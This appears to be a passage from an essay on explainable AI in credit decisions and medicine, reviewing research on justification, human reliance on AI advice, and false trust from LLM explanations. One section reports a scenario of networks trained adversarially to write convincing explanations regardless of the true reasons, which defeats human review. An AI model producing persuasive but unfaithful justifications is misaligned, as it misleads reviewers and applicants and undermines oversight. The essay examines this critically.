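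In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) makes a similar case for justifiable AI in credit scoring. Górski separates the context of discovery, or how someone reached a conclusion, from the context of justification, or the arguments they give for it. A judge who relies on an expert witness must still give reasons for the judgment, and can't simply say that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that refuses credit because of a score should likewise set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, then show how they lead to the refusal. Górski reads the right to explanation in EU law as broad enough to require this.

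Górski argues persuasively that most applicants can do little with formulas and weights. In earlier research Górski cites, even lawyers were unsure what to make of documents in which software had marked the most influential passages. But the paper goes too far in suggesting that technical explanations can't give consumers knowledge they can act on. The paper itself describes methods that tell people what to change, such as cancelling a credit card, which a legal argument for the refusal might not mention.

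### Convincing explanations of wrong decisions

Górski suggests that language models could write these justifications, with a layer of logical rules to make them more dependable. This is close to what the computer scientist Edward Lee fears. Lee, in *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, a conference talk, predicts that a badly written transparency law would lead banks to offer customers a multi-gigabyte file of arithmetic. If the law instead required explanations that people could follow, companies would train machines to produce convincing ones:

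1. One neural network receives the facts of a case and the decision, and writes a short explanation.
2. A second network tries to tell whether a person or a machine wrote it.
3. Developers train the two networks against each other, so the first gets better at passing for a person.

This training doesn't reward the first network for identifying why the original system made its decision. The network would produce arguments for the opposite decision just as readily. Lee worries that such explanations would become so convincing that people could hardly ever get a decision overturned.

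Suppose 1,000 people contest their refusals and 100 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer reads an explanation of each and investigates only the unconvincing ones, but always finds the mistake if there is one. The result depends on how often the explanations of wrong refusals are convincing:

| Type of explanation | Convincing when the refusal is right | Convincing when the refusal is wrong | Refusals investigated | Wrong refusals overturned |
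|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects the real reasons | 95% | 40% | 105 | 60 |
| Trained to convince | 95% | 95% | 50 | 5 |

The second type would look like an improvement, because reviewers would be satisfied more often and have less work to do.

In *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach give further grounds for Lee's worry. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: to improve decisions, help people challenge them, respect people's agency and strengthen the decision-maker's authority. They argue that machine-generated explanations are well suited only to the fourth. Having to write down reasons may make an official think more carefully, but a text generated after a model's output can't improve that output. They also cite research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification.

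One reply is to have the machine argue both for and against a decision and let a person choose. Lee mentions this option but considers it risky, because the person might judge the machine's arguments instead of the case. Having the machine argue both sides would at least show whether it can defend any decision.

Lee's warning applies to explanations that people judge by how convincing they sound. It applies less to a counterfactual explanation, which the lender can check by rerunning the model. Górski's logical rules might stop a language model from citing a policy the lender doesn't have, but they wouldn't show that the credit model followed the policy cited. Reviewers should therefore examine the record and reach a view before they read the justification.

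Babic and colleagues think people should write the justifications, because choosing between competing values requires human judgement. People also invent reasons after making a decision, but an applicant can question an employee, who may be held responsible for a false statement.

### Learning about the world from a model

Some people who ask for an explanation want to learn about something other than the system. Rudin points out that explaining how a model works is different from explaining how the world works. A dermatologist might ask why a model classifies certain moles as cancerous to learn more about cancer.

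Robbins (2025) accepts in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that explanations can help people who want reasons for their own sake. For example, an explanation might point to a feature that nobody had connected with skin cancer, and researchers could then test the connection. The explanation doesn't have to be perfectly faithful to the model, because further research can rule out a false lead. Chess players can also learn from the idea behind a move that a computer recommends.

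The five demands don't cover this. The dermatologist could know exactly which feature changes the model's output and still not know whether that feature has anything to do with cancer. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning from a model is uncertainty about how it connects to the real phenomenon, not its opacity. Doctors could easily read the pneumonia model, for example, but would have been wrong to conclude from it that asthma protects people.

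The lender might find that people who apply after midnight default more often. Applying late might lead people to borrow carelessly, or people with money troubles might be more likely to be awake. No explanation of the model could show which is true. To find out, the lender could ask a random half of its night-time applicants to confirm their application the next day, then compare defaults between the two halves.

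Robbins doubts that post-hoc explanations have any ethical value, because nobody can check how accurately they translate the model's calculations into human terms. This is too pessimistic about explanations that people can test. By rerunning the model with the applicant's correct income, the lender found both the cause of the refusal and an ethical reason to reverse it.

### Whether to add more categories

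A demand for justification belongs under accountability, which already includes a duty to justify decisions. The applicant who no longer wants a loan is unusual only in seeking no consequences. But the lender should answer a demand for accountability with reasons as well as a name and a complaints form. Once it has written down which facts count and why the threshold is 85%, it can give those reasons to anyone who asks, with little extra work.

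How far this duty extends depends on the decision. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that something more important can outweigh. The lender might withhold a detail that would help fraudsters, but inconvenience alone wouldn't be a good enough reason to withhold an explanation. Babic and colleagues wouldn't expect a justification for every automated financial trade, and suggest that people could receive one on request for decisions of moderate importance.

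Equal treatment should have its own category wherever a system makes decisions about people. None of the five demands covers the community group's objection to unequal refusals, and only a change in the lender's decisions would resolve it.

Learning about the world is worth adding for organizations that often receive such requests. A lender will rarely receive them, but a hospital or research laboratory might, and should pass them to people who can run experiments as well as to the team that maintains the model.

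## Checking whether the answer helped the person who asked

After answering a request, the lender could ask the person whether they are satisfied. A complaint often reveals what is missing, but praise is weaker evidence, because people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. In an experiment reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people used an AI system to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative. 70% found the system's help useful when it included explanations prepared by an expert, compared with 57% when it showed only how confident it was. The explanations didn't make their judgements significantly more accurate.

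People can also give similar ratings to explanations that differ in how much they help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists rated several formats of AI advice as about equally helpful, but were almost 10 percentage points more accurate with the best format than with the worst.

People also tend to trust reasoning that reaches a conclusion they like. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants' trust in a model's step-by-step reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. If the lender asked all its applicants to rate their decision letters, those it approved might rate them highly even if the letters were no use to applicants it refused.

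### Appropriate reliance

Researchers who study how people use AI advice usually aim for appropriate reliance, which means that people accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance.

The simplest measure is how often people's final answers agree with the system's. If people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, researchers can also count how often they switch. For numerical estimates there is the weight of advice:

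|final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If a loan officer puts an applicant's chance of repayment at 60%, sees the model's estimate of 90% and moves to 75%, the weight given to the model's estimate is 0.5, because the officer moved half of the way towards it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that measures like this describe how much people rely on a system, and that it is harder to measure whether they should have.

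Researchers don't agree on which decisions to count either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three scoring schemes. Suppose an officer and the model both start with the right answer on 80 out of 100 files. They disagree on the other 20, and the officer decides those by tossing a coin and gets 10 right. A scheme that counts every correct final decision gives the officer 90%, while one that counts only the disagreements gives 50%, which is a much better measure because the officer was guessing on those files.

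A deeper objection is that the usual definition of overreliance is incoherent. Jessica, who reported on von Luxburg's talk, gives the example of a person who correctly judges that an AI system is more likely to be right than they are, and follows its advice. If the system turns out to be wrong, most researchers would call this overreliance, although the person made the best decision they could.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a replacement. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when the two disagree, and compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Suppose an officer and the model disagree on 100 files:

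| Type of file | Number | Model right | Officer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Harvest income | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The best policy is to follow the model on ordinary files and the officer on harvest files, which gives 80 correct decisions and a reliance level of 70%. Under the usual definition, someone who did this would still have 10 cases of overreliance and 10 of underreliance.

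Guo and colleagues split what a real person loses into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. An officer who always follows the model gets 70 decisions right, and the 10 lost are all reliance loss. An officer who follows it on a random 70% of files has the ideal reliance level but gets only 58 right, and the 22 lost are all discrimination loss. This second officer can't tell a harvest file from an ordinary one, and advice to trust the model more or less would not address that problem.

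### Clear models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either how much each feature added to the price or only the result. The predictions were the same, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

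People who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions. They were no more likely to follow those predictions when doing so would have helped them, though in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in the model.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see this calculation corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. So someone can pass the test of predicting a model's outputs, which is the right test for input-output understanding, and still be worse at noticing its mistakes than someone who can't see how it works.

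The extra detail probably distracted them. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual layout, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the workings also made better corrections in an experiment where they gave their own estimates before seeing the model.

### Explanations in human and AI teams

Bansal and colleagues found that in all eight earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations, the AI was more accurate than the people. People working with the AI also did worse than the AI would have done alone, so anything that persuaded them to agree with it would have raised their scores.

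They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The studies involved 1,626 people. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed its confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words that most influenced its prediction. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

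On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers also tried showing the case for a second answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall, perhaps because people who doubted the AI's answer often couldn't work out the right one.

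### Doctors and biased predictions

The most worrying result comes from medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Each clinician was meant to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

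Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy changed by these numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps offset about 2.3 points of the harm from the biased models, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped a little, but they didn't eliminate the harm.

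One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university, reports that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. To catch the error from a heatmap, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted bone, realize that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was using age to diagnose pneumonia.

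The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, which wasn't a significant further gain. Another of the eight found that counterfactual explanations did better than two other methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but its 118 participants weren't medical experts.

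### Explanations from language models

Language models give fluent explanations whether or not their answers are right. In a small preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people answered factual questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT was wrong at first in 13 cases, and people accepted the wrong answer in nine of them. Their average confidence in those nine cases was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 when they accepted a right answer.

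Checking sources helped people answer correctly when ChatGPT was wrong. They did so 11 times across both parts of the study, and in seven of those cases they had checked its sources. In the controlled experiment that followed, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people difficult exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry with a model's answers, half of them wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve such problems. The published figures imply these rates:

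| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Presenting arguments on both sides looks promising, but the study by Palod and colleagues is too small to rank the formats. They conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides improve people's judgement. The figures don't fully support this, because people who saw the full reasoning were right 60.4% of the time, as often as those who saw both sides, and most of the extra answers they accepted were right. Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the rates in the last column could easily be off by 10 points.

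Spitzer and colleagues found the clearest benefit. They asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, some without AI and others with advice from GPT-4. Those who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning did 12.2 percentage points better than those without AI, and 7.2 points better than those who saw the model's standard answer, which had little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a brief justification, was much less useful.

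Some of that benefit probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave its standard answer. The benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format. They note that this left out the cases where advice mattered most. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was correct, still favoured the reasoning.

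The radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, roughly as often as those who saw the standard answer, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have made them better at catching errors. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so they could become more accurate by agreeing with it more often.

### What the successful studies have in common

Explanations seem to help most when the system is better at the task than the person. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed a study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, a task at which the AI was far more accurate than they were. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. The random highlights contained no information about the review, so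 they probably helped by making people more willing to believe the AI.

A study can also find a benefit because it leaves out cases where the system is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, as its authors acknowledge, so anyone who always followed the advice would have scored perfectly.

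Feedback may matter too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 370 results from 74 studies. They compared each human–AI team with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, on a standardized scale where zero means no difference. Teams with explanations scored −0.31 when people never learned the right answers and 0.30 when they did. A plausible reason is that people can't learn which explanations to distrust unless they find out when the system was wrong.

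But only 24 of the results combined explanations with feedback, and their interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every beer and book review, and showing explanations alongside the AI's confidence score still brought no further benefit, so feedback doesn't guarantee that explanations will help. The lender's officers may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, but they could practise on old files with known outcomes.

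Guo, Ustun and Hullman also offer a way to predict whether an explanation is worth testing. An explanation calculated from a file and the model's output adds no information to them, so it would be useless to an ideal reader. It can help real people only by drawing their attention to something they would have missed. When the researchers reanalysed the beer and book reviews, they found that the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people hadn't already picked up from the text.

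### Who uses explanations in practice

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) found that most explanation tools then in use served the engineers who built the models, usually for debugging, rather than the people the models affected. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) added that much of the research on explaining models had never reached end users or regulators.

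More recent evidence is more limited. In a small survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, far more respondents had wanted to debug a model than to comply with regulations, which fits the older pattern. But the survey covered only people who use explanation methods, so it can't show how many refused applicants receive a useful explanation.

Even professionals may lose interest. A researcher who had studied decision-support software in acute care commented on Jessica's post that clinicians typically stopped using such tools after a month or two because the tools added little. This is only one person's impression, but the lender can easily check how many of its staff still open the explanations after three months.

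### A test with and without the answer

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for doctors, begins its checklist for medical AI by asking what decision the tool changes. The lender should start there too. Suppose it wants to give its two reviewers a chart of the factors behind each approval that its second model disputes. It could test the chart like this:

1. Before anyone sees a result, write down the decision (release the money or stop it), who makes it, and how large an improvement would justify the cost.
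2. Measure how well the reviewers decide without the chart. If they already stop 95% of bad loans, there is little left to gain.
3. Take past loans with known outcomes and choose at random which files come with the chart.
4. Include plenty of loans that the model was wrong to approve, and report the results for these separately.
5. Compare the reviewers with the simplest alternatives, such as releasing every loan or stopping every loan.

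Suppose the reviewers see 100 good loans and 100 bad ones under each condition. As before, a good loan earns $1,500 and a bad one loses $8,500:

| Result | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Good loans released | 80 | 92 |
| Bad loans stopped | 60 | 48 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Total loss | $220,000 | $304,000 |

Overall accuracy is the same, but the chart costs the lender another $84,000 because it makes the reviewers more willing to approve any loan. They might still say they like it because it makes each file quicker to read. Stopping all 200 loans would have lost the lender nothing, so the reviewers need much better help than this chart.

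A difference between 60 and 48 bad loans could still be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the lender would need about 270 bad loans in each condition. Adding an equal number of good loans brings the total to 1,080 files, which would take two people 27 working days if each read 20 a day.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, cite evidence that tests that are easier to run, such as asking people to predict the model's output, are poor at predicting success in real tasks.

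The same approach works for refusal letters. The lender could send a new version to a random half of refused applicants and compare how many in each half are approved when they reapply. If the new version adds something the lender owes all of them, such as a way to appeal, the lender shouldn't withhold it from half. It can send everyone the new letter, compare the months before and after the change, and check that nothing else changed at the same time.

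### When the answer met a different demand

An answer can be accurate, clear and well liked without meeting the needs of the person who asked. Suppose the lender sends 200 refused applicants a chart of the factors that weighed most, and 160 of them (80%) say in a survey that it was easy to understand. The lender had recorded the wrong income for 20 of the applicants, who therefore most needed help. The chart correctly shows them that low income was the main factor, but it doesn't include a contact who can correct the figure. Only three of them get their refusals reviewed, and the other 17 are no better off.

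What people do after receiving an answer is often the best sign of a mismatch:

| What the person received | What they do next | What they probably needed |
|---|---|---|
| A chart of factors | Phone to ask who can change the decision | Accountability |
| A reason for every approval | Go on checking files by hand | Redundancy |
| The model's overall accuracy | Ask for the figure for their own branch | Data diversity |
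| The name of a complaints manager | Ask the manager what to change before reapplying | Input-output understanding |
| A list of the cases that went wrong | Ask whether it will happen again | Failure analysis |

The lender can look for these signs in its phone records and emails without surveying anyone. It should also follow up with applicants who stop contacting it, because those who have given up and those who are satisfied look the same in the records.

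### When the answers conflict

Several demands often arrive at once, especially after a failure. When the supplier's change of units caused 700 wrong refusals, the applicants would have wanted immediate corrections, while the engineer would have wanted the data left untouched. The lender can satisfy both by copying the records before correcting them. It can resolve many other apparent conflicts by changing the order of the work or giving different people different answers.

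Liao and colleagues note that an engineer debugging a model may insist on a faithful explanation, while a layperson may accept a less faithful one if it is shorter. The lender can write both a full report and a one-page letter, as long as someone checks that the letter doesn't contradict the report.

Explanations can also weaken a second check, because reviewers who read the model's reasons first are more likely to repeat its mistakes. Having reviewers decide before they see the reasons also avoids this problem.

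Gaming is harder to deal with. If the lender tells applicants that a bank balance of $3,000 would improve their chances, some will save the money, which may make them safer borrowers. Others will borrow it from a friend for a week. Keeping the rule secret would stop the second group, but it would also deprive the first of useful advice. Changing the input is usually better, for instance to the average balance over six months, which is much harder to fake. The lender can then publish the rule and compare repayment with the model's predictions. If the model gives people who followed the advice a 90% chance of repayment and only 80% of them repay, either they are gaming the rule or the balance never had much to do with repayment. In both cases the model needs to change. Secrecy makes more sense for fraud checks, where almost everyone who would use the details is dishonest.

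Disclosure can also expose other people's data. An applicant might ask why the lender approved a neighbour with a similar income, and the answer could reveal the neighbour's debts. The lender can instead compare the applicant with an invented borrower who would just qualify. If only three newcomers borrowed from one branch, publishing their repayment rate could reveal who defaulted. The lender can combine branches until the groups are large enough to hide individual borrowers, and let an independent reviewer examine the detailed figures in confidence.

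Some conflicts will remain. The engineer may want to keep every application indefinitely in case of a future investigation, while applicants want the lender to delete their data. The lender could keep full records until the deadline for complaints has passed and then remove whatever identifies people, but this will make some later investigations impossible. A named manager should make such choices, starting with what the law requires and then giving priority to whoever would suffer harm that the lender couldn't later repair. When people get less than they asked for, the manager should tell them what the lender is withholding and why, so that they can challenge the decision.
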